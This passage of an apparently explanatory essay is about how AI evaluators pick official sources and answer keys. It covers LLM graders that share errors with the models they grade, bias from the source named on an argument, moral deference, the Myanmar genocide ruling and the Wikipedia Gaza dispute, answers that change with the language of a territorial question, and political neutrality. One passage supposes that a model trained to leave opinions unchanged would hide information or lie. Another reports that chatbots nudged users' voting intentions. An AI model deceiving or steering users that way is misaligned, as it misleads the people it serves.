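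Other public bodies have had similar problems. CISAC mentions a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency in which 26 of 492 footnotes were incorrect. Retraction Watch's *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references* recounts that the World Bank took down a report with nonexistent references after journalists asked about it. By then, people had downloaded it 133 times. In August 2026, the OECD's *AI-Generated Government Report Sparks Public Outcry in Poland* described a report on Poland's national brand as largely AI-generated and full of errors. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps a database of AI incidents, labels its own summary of the Polish case as AI-generated.

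A plausible but wrong sentence with a real citation is much harder to catch than an invented citation, which anyone can look up. If a civil servant drafts a paragraph with one chatbot and an evaluator later uses that paragraph to grade another chatbot's answer, the paragraph and the answer may share an error from web pages both models were trained on. The evaluator would record a match with an official source, although both texts came from AI models. Insulating an agency from political pressure doesn't prevent this, because its staff can use a chatbot without any such pressure.

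An evaluator can reduce the risk by relying on the agency's measurements, such as survey results or laboratory data, rather than its written summaries. Official text from before chatbots became common is also safer, though it may well be out of date.

### Sources that cite each other

A claim can appear in more and more sources without any new evidence for it. Suppose a chatbot invents a figure and a ministry publishes it. A newspaper quotes the ministry, an encyclopedia cites the newspaper, and a company trains its next model on all of them. A user who checks that model's answer about the figure will find it repeated on several respectable sites, none of which verified it.

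Part of this happened with Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* (Jessica, 2026), an article on a statistics blog, describes how people spread the claim that Pangram wrongly flags an unusually large share of writing by African, Caribbean and non-native English speakers. The claim had no solid evidence but entered the record, and AI search results began to promote it, although existing audits of writing by non-native speakers challenged it. A reader who saw the claim in an article and then asked an AI search engine about it would have counted the same rumour twice.

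A reader can check whether sources are independent by tracing each citation back to someone who measured or witnessed the thing in question. Two reports that rely on the same measurement count as one source. Current chatbots are quite good at this patient work if a user asks, though many would have to be told to count original sources rather than pages. Tracing citations can also show that hardly any independent evidence exists, as with the origin of COVID-19.

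### When the grader is also an AI

Evaluators often use one language model to grade another because human graders are slow and expensive. In the simplest version, the grader's own answers serve as the answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on standard questions with known answers. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The overstatement was especially large for models from the grader's own company. Each grader also marked down models more accurate than itself.

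The problem in the worked example of the flawed key also occurs with real models. It matters more as models improve, because the newest model is often better than its grader, so some of the errors marked against it will be the grader's. *Correlated Errors* recommends checking each grader against known correct answers, separately for every model it grades, because the size of the distortion depends on the particular combination of grader and model.

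Using a grader from another company helps only partly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with "decision models", a different kind of AI judge, on work that people had already rated. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than either agreed with the human ratings. Even at high effort, the language models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model had made with confidence. The study did not establish whether the cause was similar training, an overly literal reading of the instructions or something else. Where the human raters disagreed, some of the shared "errors" may not have been errors. Still, agreement between two AI judges is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judges.

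Even careful studies use graders related to the models they grade. In the 37-country comparison, Waight and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge answers from OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude Opus to judge answers from Anthropic's. This matters less here because the judge only had to pick the more pro-government of two answers from the same model. Human raters had also found the same pattern for China.

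### Why a statement against interest is stronger evidence

How much a statement proves also depends on what the speaker would gain from it. Suppose someone accuses an army of shelling a hospital, and the accusation is as likely to be true as false. The defence ministry will admit it 20% of the time if the army did it, and 1% of the time, by mistake, if it didn't. An admission then raises the probability that the army did it from 50% to 95%. A denial raises the probability that it didn't from 50% to only 55%, because the ministry would probably have denied it either way.

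The same ministry can therefore be an excellent source for one answer and nearly worthless for the other. By this reasoning, price data that contradict a president are stronger evidence when they come from the president's own government, as the data on America.gov did.

Agreement between sources with opposed interests can be stronger evidence than agreement between independent sources. Li and colleagues found that Russian state media wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian state media wrote that Russia "annexed" it. Both descriptions imply that Russia took control of the peninsula. The two governments want readers to believe opposite things, so their outlets are unlikely to make the same error about that fact.

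Loi, a philosopher at the University of Milan, defends this kind of reasoning in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), but only on three conditions. The source must really have made the statement, making it must have disadvantaged the source in a way that gives us a reason to trust it, and we must know enough about the circumstances to judge that. A speaker may admit a small weakness because audiences then believe the rest, and Loi cites a popular guide to persuasion that recommends this tactic.

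### How AI systems treat the name on an argument

Loi also tested whether AI systems use information about sources sensibly. An earlier study, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), had suggested that they don't. Germani and Spitale had four models evaluate 4,800 statements. In one case that Loi discusses, a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the researchers attributed it to "a person from China". Germani and Spitale call the overall pattern anti-Chinese bias. Loi suspects something narrower, because the model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government.

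To test this idea, Loi registered a study in advance and collected 2,976 usable ratings from five chat models and one specialised evaluator. The study used six short arguments, one for each side of three topics: US policy on AI, Germany's limit on public borrowing and Swiss nuclear energy. Each model rated the strength of the same argument several times, in separate requests that attributed it to different organisations.

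The clearest result came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. It gave an argument about AI and national security an average score of 0.359 out of 1 when the text carried the name of CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it carried the name of the College Republicans. For an argument about civil rights, the averages were 0.742 with CODEPINK's name and 0.721 with the College Republicans'. The effect of the name depended on what the organisation was supposedly arguing, whereas a simple preference for Republicans should have produced about the same gap for both texts.

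The model explanations that Loi read included doubts that the named source would hold the view attributed to it. It is reasonable to doubt that CODEPINK wrote a hawkish memo, but that doubt should affect a judgment about authorship, not a rating of the argument's strength, because the memo's reasoning is the same whoever wrote it.

No model in the study rated the texts without a name attached, so we can't tell whether GPT-6 Sol penalised CODEPINK or favoured the College Republicans. GPT-4o and the specialised evaluator showed only small effects. Loi read the models' explanations for just five pairs, which he chose after collecting the ratings, and an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its rating. The fit between source and argument is therefore a plausible but unestablished explanation of the largest gaps.

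A smaller exploratory test shows why explicit rules might help. Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for loosening Germany's borrowing limit at 0.65 with no name attached and 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a former finance minister known for strict budgets, explaining that support from such an unlikely person made the case more credible. But it lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when it was attributed to the Social Democrat Saskia Esken, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's. So the model counted a surprising view in favour of one argument and against the other. It gave the ratings one after another in the same conversation, which may have affected them.

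### Loi's "Platonic" and "Liberal" rules

Loi describes two kinds of rule a developer could adopt. Under a "Platonic" rule, the system judges an argument by its logic and evidence and by default ignores who made it. Under a "Liberal" rule, the system may consider the source, but it must explain how and why, apply the same reasoning to all sides, and let people challenge it. "Liberal" here does not refer to party politics.

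The Platonic rule is right for anything a reader can check directly. For example, the validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on who wrote it. The rule is also easy to test, because an auditor can change the name on a text and see whether the rating changes. But the rule works poorly for testimony. If a ministry reports what its inspectors found in a closed factory, there is hardly any reasoning to assess, and a system that ignored the ministry's record and interests would discard most of the evidence.

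A defender of the Platonic rule could add exceptions, such as extra credit for statements against interest. Loi replies that nobody can list them all in advance, because departing from one's side is harder for some people and institutions than for others. That is true, but it doesn't show that a developer should leave the matter to the model's judgment. Loi accepts that two systems could follow the Liberal norms and still reach different conclusions. An auditor who finds a gap between CODEPINK and the College Republicans would then have to decide whether it reflects bias or good judgment, and a developer with a political preference could always call it judgment. The system's idea of what a source "should" think may also be a stereotype. Loi wants it to rest on the source's documented positions, which helps much more with well-known organisations than with "a person from China".

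Loi's most useful proposal, which works under either rule, is that a system should judge separately whether the argument is good, whether the source is credible on the subject, and whether the source really said it. An auditor can then use the name-swapping test to check that the first answer doesn't change, and examine the stated reasons for the other two. For a chatbot that reports official findings, this seems clearly better than one overall score.

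Loi uses "source independence" to mean ignoring who makes a claim. Statistical independence is very different, because a system can only find out whether two sources share their errors if it knows who wrote each one and where they got their information. None of Loi's eight principles requires a system to check for shared errors, but one of them, provenance, would have it show where each claim came from. A user who could see that the chatbot's answer and the agency's page came from the same press release would know to count them as one source.

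## Moral claims, and claims that mix fact with judgement

A reader can trace an unemployment figure back to the people who ran the survey. It is much less clear where tracing the claim that slavery is wrong would lead. Nearly every government now bans slavery, but none based its ban on a measurement of wrongness, and many once allowed it. An evaluator needs some idea of what makes a moral answer correct before choosing an official source for moral questions.

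### What "correct" could mean

Philosophers disagree about this, and their views lead to very different answer keys.

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or decides. On this view, slavery was wrong in 1750 even though most governments permitted it. If realists are right, a moral answer key can be mistaken, just as the reference standard for a medical test can, and an official body's view is at best evidence of the right answer. But doctors can sometimes check a diagnosis by waiting to see whether the patient falls ill, and no similar check exists for moral claims.

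Relativists think that a moral claim is true or false only relative to the standards of some society or person. A relativist's answer key must be labelled with whose standards it records, and a company with users in a hundred countries might need a hundred keys. Official sources do much better on this view, because laws and opinion polls are decent evidence of a country's standards. A drawback of relativism, at least in its simplest version, is that anyone who opposes what their whole society accepts, as the first abolitionists did, is mistaken by definition.

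Expressivists think that a person who calls slavery wrong is mainly expressing an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing anything. In the simplest version, moral claims are neither true nor false, so an answer key can't be correct about them. Many later expressivists accept that moral claims can be called true, but think that calling a claim true is a way of endorsing it. On this view, an evaluator who writes an answer key for moral questions takes a moral stand with every entry and can't pass the responsibility on to a source.

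A developer can do a lot without choosing between these views. On any of them, it makes sense to check the factual claims in a moral argument and whether a chatbot gives the same verdict on two cases that differ only in the names. But only relativism gives officials authority over moral claims comparable to a legislature's authority over a filing deadline.

### The argument against moral deference

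Even if the realists are right and some people know more about morality than others, many philosophers find it odd to take those people's word on moral questions. Hills (2009), *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to see that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

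*The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (McGrath, 2009) focuses on "pure" cases, in which a person defers on the moral question itself rather than on a fact behind it. If a vet tells Eleanor how much pigs suffer on certain farms and she draws her own moral conclusion, she has deferred only on a fact, and few people would find that odd.

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person who takes a fact on a reliable speaker's word usually lacks nothing important.
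2. A person who takes a moral view on a reliable speaker's word does lack something important.
3. What they lack is an understanding of why the view is right, which a speaker's word can't provide.
4. Acting well means acting for the reasons that make the action right, and that requires understanding.
5. So people have strong reasons to work out moral questions themselves instead of deferring.

Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can explain it in their own words and work out what follows for a similar case, such as buying leather shoes, but Eleanor can do neither.

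Most critics accept that Eleanor is missing something but doubt that she should have ignored her friend. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a philosophy blog post, grants that a speaker's word gives knowledge at best, but argues that something less than ideal need not be bad. Eleanor can stop eating meat before she has thought through the reasons.

Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that speakers can pass on reasons as well as verdicts. If the friend adds that pigs suffer, Eleanor can give up meat for that reason. Hills accepts that she can learn the reason this way, but denies that knowing a reason amounts to understanding it. Jones and Schroeter also think that people who deliberate together sometimes have to defer a little, and that those who trust themselves too much to defer can derail the discussion.

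The most convincing reply is Enoch's (2014) argument from risk in *A Defense of Moral Deference*. Enoch imagines a man who tends to support his country's wars when they start and regret it later, while a friend usually judges them correctly from the beginning. When the next war starts, the man would do better to follow the friend, because relying on his own judgment would mean accepting a greater risk of wronging other people for the sake of his own moral understanding. Hills herself allows that there are probably situations in which a person should defer, so the two sides are closer than they first appear.

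Enoch's example works because the friend has a track record. Peter Singer argued more generally in 1972 that someone with time to gather the facts and practice in spotting bad arguments should reach better moral conclusions than someone with neither. That is plausible, but an outsider can't use it to work out whom to trust. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains why moral deference seems odd by comparing it with giving up one's own view for an equal's, which is suspicious on any subject. If that is right, deference should seem less odd when one person is clearly the better judge. But no later event can confirm a moral judgement in the way an eclipse confirms an astronomer's prediction. We can tell that the abolitionists judged well, though only by relying on moral views they helped to spread.

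### Whether the argument applies to a chatbot

The objection applies most clearly when a user wants a bare verdict. If Eleanor asks a chatbot whether eating meat is wrong and it answers "yes", she is no better off than she was with her friend. If it describes what happens on farms, sets out the main arguments and explains where people disagree, she can build her own understanding, and most of the objection no longer applies. She can also keep asking for reasons after most friends would have lost patience.

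Informing people about a moral question is hard to separate from instructing them. A chatbot that gives four arguments against eating meat and one in favour has steered the user without stating a verdict. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses the worry that relying on other people's moral views damages one's character. Someone who puts every dilemma to a chatbot may get little practice at judging for themselves, even if the answers are balanced.

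This argument is no reason for a chatbot to avoid saying that slavery was wrong, because it is about what listeners should do with a moral claim, not whether speakers may make one.

This argument has more force against a developer who copies moral verdicts from an official body into an answer key. The developer has Eleanor's problem, because a list of verdicts doesn't show what follows in a case the body never considered. Hills' account of understanding suggests a better test, in which an evaluator could ask the chatbot for its reasons, change a morally relevant detail, and see whether the verdict changes too.

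### Four official standards

National law is a good guide where the law itself changes what is right. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Keeping left became reckless that day because other drivers relied on the new rule. Many tax and contract duties are similar, and a chatbot can defer to the statute on them almost as it would on a registration deadline.

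No legislature could make slavery right by permitting it. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it a crime to hide someone escaping from slavery, even in states that had abolished slavery. Under an answer key based on federal law, it would have been wrong for a family in Boston to shelter that person.

Human rights treaties can correct a single country's law. The UN Convention against Torture rules out every excuse for torture, including war and a superior's orders, and more than 170 countries have joined it. Their governments gave up an excuse that many of them might have liked to keep, so their agreement has some of the weight of a statement against interest. It has less weight where a government never expected anyone to enforce the treaty. But if a user asks whether an emergency can justify torture, the treaty is still a better source than a law that one country passed out of fear.

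But treaties also contain whatever the negotiating governments insisted on. The Forced Labour Convention of 1930, which aimed to end forced labour, let colonial powers keep imposing it for public purposes during a transitional period. They could force men aged 18 to 45, who had no say in the text, to work for up to 60 days a year.

Ethics committees are useful when people need a limit and can't agree on the principle behind it. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists not keep human embryos for research beyond 14 days after fertilisation, and Parliament made this law in 1990. People who disagreed about the moral standing of an embryo got a clear rule and published reasons they could criticise, and a chatbot can explain both the rule and the reasons.

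A committee's approval can also make a terrible practice look respectable. From 1932, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them, and continued after penicillin became the standard cure. In 1969 the CDC convened a panel to consider whether to stop the study, and the panel advised continuing. The study ended only in 1972, after a newspaper reported on it. The panel consisted of medical experts and was not an ethics committee in the modern sense, but it considered the kind of question that ethics committees now handle.

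Public opinion matters most where people's expectations create the duty. It is unfair to leave no tip in a US restaurant, where waiters' pay depends on tips, but not in Japan, where a tip may only embarrass them. A survey of diners and waiters in either country would be good evidence of what is fair there. But surveys were a bad guide to whether marriage between Black and white people was acceptable. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of it in 1958 and 94% in 2021. Anyone who treats opinion as the standard has to say that these marriages were unacceptable in 1958 and had become acceptable by 2021.

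In all the bad cases, the people harmed by the decision had little or no part in making it. That is a useful warning sign for an evaluator considering an official moral standard, but it can't replace moral judgment. Farm animals, for example, have no say in any law, and people disagree about whether that counts against the laws on farming. Critics also couldn't have recognised the failure of any of the four standards from the standard itself. They relied on moral views that the official source didn't supply.

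### The parts of the word "genocide"

Most disputes that reach a chatbot mix moral questions with factual ones. An accusation of genocide, for example, has factual, legal and moral parts, and different bodies have authority over each. The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as any of five kinds of act, including killing, committed "with intent to destroy, in whole or in part" a national, ethnic, racial or religious group.

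| Part | Example | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | How many civilians did the army kill, and on whose orders? | Investigators with access to the place, the records and the witnesses |
| Legal | Do the acts and the intent meet the Convention's definition? | The International Court of Justice (ICJ) for states; criminal courts for individuals |
| Moral | Should other countries risk their soldiers' lives to stop it? | No official body |

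Intent is partly a factual question and partly a legal one. Commanders' aims are a matter of fact, but judges need a legal rule for how much evidence is enough to infer them.

The clearest example of what a court can settle is a ruling by the ICJ, the United Nations' highest court. On 19 November 2026 it decided by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide in 2017 against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. According to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026), the court had never before found a state guilty of committing genocide. The judges found that Myanmar's forces had killed about 10,000 Rohingya, and they rejected the defence that this was a legitimate operation against insurgents. AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports that Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great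 disappointment".

The court's ruling is final and binding, so a chatbot can present Myanmar's legal responsibility as settled. But like the scorer in Hart's example, the court can make a final ruling that is wrong.

The lack of a genocide finding by the ICJ is only weak evidence that genocide didn't happen. Until November 2026, an answer key that accepted only ICJ findings would have listed no state as guilty of committing genocide, not even Nazi Germany. The court's rules of evidence also make such findings rare. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), written before the ruling, explains that the court demands "fully conclusive" evidence. When the court has to infer intent from conduct, genocidal intent must be the only inference that anyone could reasonably draw. Because this standard is so strict, a finding of genocide is strong evidence that it happened,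 but the court can miss real cases.

The legal meaning of genocide can also change. Cohen and Shany's *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) argues that the court's new approach makes it hard to tell genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Legal experts quoted in The Straits Times' *Myanmar genocide judgment may bolster Gaza case against Israel* (2026) think the ruling establishes that a state can have genocidal intent and a military objective at the same time. A chatbot that learned the law from older commentary may well get the current meaning wrong.

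### Wikipedia's article on Gaza

The question of military objectives matters for Gaza because Israel maintains that its war there aimed to destroy Hamas and free the hostages taken in the attack of 7 October 2023. In December 2023 an editor started a Wikipedia article called "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". Editors renamed it "Gaza genocide" in 2024 after a long debate. Ynetnews' *Amid Gaza war, Wikipedia editors conclude Israel guilty of genocide* reports that supporters of the new title relied on what they saw as a broad academic consensus. Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) points out that chatbots get a large share of their information from Wikipedia, so the choice of title affects more than the site's readers.

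By autumn 2025 the official bodies had said different things:

- The ICJ had ordered Israel in January 2024 to take all measures in its power to prevent genocidal acts. It had not decided whether Israel was committing genocide, and that case will probably last until at least 2029.
- A commission of inquiry created by the UN Human Rights Council had concluded in September 2025 that Israel was committing genocide. Its members work independently and do not speak for the UN.
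- The International Association of Genocide Scholars had reached the same conclusion, as had many individual scholars, though others disagreed.
- South Africa and several other governments accused Israel of genocide. Israel and some of its allies rejected the charge.

On 2 November 2025 Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales wrote on the discussion page of a Wikipedia article that it needed immediate correction because it stated in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was committing genocide, although the claim was "highly contested". Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to describe disputes without engaging in them, and no majority of editors can override it. Wales proposed opening the article with a sentence about the governments, NGOs and legal bodies that had used or rejected the description. He also wanted the article to separate what happened from its legal classification. The Signpost,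 Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, quotes his statement at length in a draft report, which Wales feared might misrepresent his views.

Editors replied that they had spent dozens of hours debating the wording and that the article reflected the latest consensus. One asked why Wikipedia should give "obviously partisan opinions of commentators and governments" the same weight as those of largely impartial UN experts and scholars. Wales answered, "Because that's what neutrality demands." The policy is less clear than his answer, since it calls for giving each view its "due weight". The two sides disagreed about whose opinions should count towards that weight.

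Wales had a good point about the law. The only court that can decide Israel's responsibility as a state had not done so, and a reader of the first sentence could easily think it had. His proposal to separate the description of Israel's conduct from its classification would also have helped readers see where people disagree. Israel's former prime minister Ehud Olmert, for example, saw evidence of war crimes in the high death toll and the blockade of aid, but did not think they amounted to genocide.

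The editors had the better argument about governments. Israel is the accused, South Africa is its opponent in court, and other governments have alliances to protect. If a government's denial is enough for a charge to be treated as disputed, any accused state can get that result by denying the charge. Wales' proposed sentence would also have hidden that the commission had examined evidence, while many governments had only taken a position. The scholars' agreement deserves considerable weight, but some of them use broader definitions than the Convention's, so a scholar and a judge could give different answers without either being wrong.

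Both camps also attacked the people involved, but these attacks don't show whether the article's first sentence was accurate. CAIR (2025), a Muslim civil rights group in the US, argued that Wales was unfit to comment because he had called himself "a strong supporter of Israel" and accepted a $1 million award from Tel Aviv University. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, says in *Damage Done* that bias still shapes Wikipedia and that nobody has reviewed the work of banned editors. Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) describes twenty years of attacks from the pro-Israel side and connects them to attempts to influence AI.

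In November 2026 the article still opened by describing the Gaza genocide as a fact. Mann (2026) argues in *After Myanmar* that the Myanmar ruling has since made the legal case against Israel considerably stronger, but that political pressure may make the court more cautious about Israel. If he is right about the pressure, the eventual judgment will be less insulated from politics than a court's judgment should be.

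A chatbot, unlike an encyclopedia, doesn't have to choose a title and a first sentence. It can report that the commission and many genocide scholars have found genocide, that Israel denies it and that the ICJ has not yet ruled, and then discuss the evidence on intent. An evaluator whose answer key allowed only "yes" or "no" would have to mark this response wrong, although it is more accurate than either.

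### Territorial disputes

The most obvious official sources on a disputed territory are the governments that claim it. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, tested how language models answer questions about such territories. They built BorderLines, a set of 726 multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories, from a list on English Wikipedia. One question is whether Ceuta is a territory of Spain or Morocco, and the others have the same form. The researchers asked each question in English and in the main language of every claimant, using 49 languages in total.

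The list names a single controlling country for 161 of the territories. Li and colleagues compared the models' answers with it but called the result a "concurrence score" instead of accuracy, because the answers are in dispute. To measure bias, they took the rate at which a model named the controlling country when asked in that country's language, subtracted the rate when asked in rival claimants' languages, and divided the difference by the second rate. A model that answers the same way in every language scores zero. These are the results for GPT-4, the strongest model they tested:

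| Instruction | In the controlling country's language | In rival claimants' languages | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the likeliest country | 76.9% | 63.2% | 21.6% |
| Answer as a UN peacekeeper | 74.6% | 67.7% | 10.2% |
| Answer as a citizen of the claimant country | 80.6% | 60.3% | 33.8% |

GPT-4 answered that Crimea belongs to Russia when asked in Russian, though it mentioned that other countries recognise it as Ukrainian. When the question was in Ukrainian, it answered that Crimea belongs to Ukraine and called the annexation illegal. With the peacekeeper instruction, it answered "Ukraine" in both languages. But for territories that no single country controls, the instruction reduced agreement between languages from 65.6% to 56.3%.

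Israel controls the Golan Heights, but most countries recognise the territory as Syrian. When the researchers told GPT-4 to reason from religion and language, it answered in Hebrew that the population's Judaism pointed to Israel, and in Arabic that the population's Islam pointed to Syria. The population is roughly half Jewish and half Druze, so the model's choice of facts followed the language of the question.

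Answers from models newer than GPT-4 still vary by language. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested how far recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models agreed, in 112 languages, with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine. Each language's score was the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but much more in Ukrainian (−70) than in Russian (−45). Countries whose languages produced more pro-Ukrainian answers also tended to give Ukraine more aid relative to their wealth (the correlation between score and aid was −0.71).

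Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in the training data may explain the pattern, though he did not trace any. Poor model performance in some languages could also explain part of it. The score closest to zero, −27, was for Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little text online. A model that handles a language poorly might rate both kinds of statement about equally, which would look like a shift towards Russia.

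*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), however, compared answers in English, Chinese, Russian and French and concluded that switching languages did not significantly change how the models portrayed countries. It used different models and questions, so both results may be correct. An evaluator can easily check whether language affects a model's answers by asking in the languages of both claimants, as *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) did in Turkish and Greek about the Aegean islands.

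Consistent answers across languages only show that a model treats its users alike, since the answers could favour the same government in every language. "Is Crimea a territory of Russia or Ukraine?" is hard to answer partly because it could be about who controls the peninsula, whom other countries recognise as its owner, or who ought to have it. Observers can establish who is in control, and rival governments often agree about that. Governments decide for themselves whom to recognise, so each is the best source on its own position, and UN votes record many of these positions. Only the question of who ought to have the territory has no suitable official source. Outside governments are not much more impartial than the claimants, since they often support their allies. In 2019, for example, the United States broke with most other countries and recognised the Golan Heights as Israeli.

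## Neutrality, and the rules AI companies write for it

A chatbot might be able to discuss who ought to have Crimea without anyone at the company deciding the answer. On this proposal, the developer trains it to be neutral, which means treating the sides of an open question alike, and users draw their own conclusions. The argument is short:

1. An AI system needs an arbiter only where it takes sides.
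2. On an open question, it can avoid taking sides.
3. So on open questions it needs no arbiter.

Developers have a strong reason to want their neutrality rules to work. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an experiment from early 2024 in which people discussed politics with several language models. The researchers told the models to include their "own subjective thoughts" but did not ask them to persuade anyone. Afterwards, people of every political leaning were more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. Donald Trump won that year's popular vote by less than two points. Many millions of people use a popular chatbot, so even a small slant could matter in a close election.

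### One question, four kinds of neutrality

"Neutral" has several meanings, and a chatbot can be neutral in one sense and slanted in another. This can happen with the question "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?", a worked example in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025).

The simplest form of neutrality is to decline to answer. The chatbot replies that it doesn't discuss tax policy, and an auditor can easily confirm this. But the user learns nothing, and OpenAI regards refusing to discuss a polarising topic as "itself a form of agenda", because it implicitly endorses the status quo. That criticism seems too strong for a chatbot that declines all political questions, since its users can look elsewhere, but it is fair for one that declines selectively. A chatbot that writes speeches in favour of higher taxes but refuses to write any against them is partisan, even if each speech is fair. Fisher,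 Appel and colleagues (2025) add in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that refusals can keep members of a minority from learning what their rights are.

A chatbot can also give each side equal space, for instance a hundred words for higher taxes and a hundred against. Anyone can count the words, but the count doesn't show whether the chatbot paired one side's best argument with the other side's worst. A balanced answer can also leave out the most useful evidence. OpenAI's sample answer has one paragraph on how higher taxes can pay for public services and may be fairer, and another on how they may discourage investment and lead rich people to move their money abroad. It leaves out how large any of these effects might be, so a reader can't tell whether a particular proposal would raise a lot of money or hardly any, though economists have estimates that would help.

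The third version compares answers to mirrored requests. If one user asks for an essay arguing that taxes on the wealthy should rise and another asks for the opposite essay, the chatbot is neutral if it helps both equally well, even if neither essay is balanced. An auditor can make the comparison without having a view on taxes, which is probably why companies like this version. But two equally bad essays would pass. The method also gives the wrong result on settled questions, because a chatbot should not argue that vaccines cause autism as readily and confidently as it argues that they don't.

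Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes a fourth version called "maximum equal approval". The best answer is one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on every side. It can include other perspectives too. To measure this, researchers would show candidate answers to supporters and opponents of higher taxes. Suppose they got these results:

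| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% |
| B | 55% | 55% |
| C | 70% | 70% |
| D | 72% | 76% |

Answer C beats A under Stray's definition, even though A has the higher average approval. C also beats B, which is equally fair to the two sides but pleases fewer people on both. Answer D fails a strict requirement of equal percentages, but Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, and at least 72% of each side approve of D. The second description seems better, because requiring exact equality would mean choosing an answer that both sides like less.

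Stray presents the idea as a way to put numbers on Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Unlike a majority vote, it gives a side with a fifth of the population as much weight as a side with four fifths. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a side. If the survey adds a third group that wants to abolish income tax, the highest approval an answer can get from every group will probably fall, and the winning answer may change.

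Stray explains why training a chatbot to have no effect on people's opinions would go wrong. A developer could repeat the voting experiment, adjusting the model until nobody's intentions moved, but the result would be a system trained to stop people from changing their minds. It might argue against a user who was starting to have doubts, hide relevant information, or lie. Someone who supports a tax because they think it would pay for the whole health service ought to be able to find out that it wouldn't. If the facts are on one side, a good answer will persuade some people, so a shift in opinion doesn't prove bias.

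### Whether full neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI system can be fully neutral. The core of the argument is philosophical:

1. A neutral response favours no political viewpoint over another.
2. A response that takes a position favours that position, and a moderate position is as political as any other.
3. A response that takes no position favours whichever side is already stronger.
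4. So no response is neutral.

Under the second premise, a compromise between two sides is not neutral, because "raise taxes a little" is a policy with its own supporters and opponents. The premise still allows describing both sides without taking a position between them. Fisher and colleagues object to this as well, arguing that neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Someone who thinks the other side should not get a hearing will not regard a fair description of both as neutral.

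The third premise depends on what "favours" means. If it means "leaves better off", silence about taxes may well favour the people who benefit from current tax law, but hardly anything is neutral in that sense. A football referee who applies the offside rule equally to both teams will hurt the team that attacks more, yet most people would still call the referee neutral. The argument therefore works well against the idea that a chatbot could have neutral effects, but is much weaker against the idea that it could treat people alike. Fisher and colleagues point out that nobody can be sure of a response's consequences or of a decision-maker's intentions, but an auditor can observe how a chatbot treats two mirrored requests.

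They also give technical reasons. Training text and the people who rate sample answers both have leanings, and developers can't remove all of them. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a system that is balanced on average may still give one user a slanted answer, and that user doesn't see the other answers that balance it.

Fisher and colleagues' conclusion is more moderate than their title. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and describe eight techniques for getting closer to it. Some resemble the versions above. Others are labeling a slanted answer as slanted, giving every user the same answer, giving each user a system that shares their politics, and relying on variety among the systems on the market. They rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and find that none does well on all five.

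Giving every user the same answer comes closest to neutrality, failing only on user control. The condition is *M*(*x*|*K*) ≈ *M*(*x*|*L*), where *M*(*x*|*K*) is the system's response to question *x* given information *K* about the user, and *L* is information about a different user. This helps against flattery, but a chatbot that told everyone to vote for the same party would meet the condition. A developer would have to combine it with something like mirrored requests or Stray's survey.

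Variety among systems has a different weakness, which is that the market could be balanced between left-wing and right-wing chatbots while each person used only one. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer models that reinforce their existing views, so this outcome is quite likely if users choose freely.

### The decision that comes before neutrality

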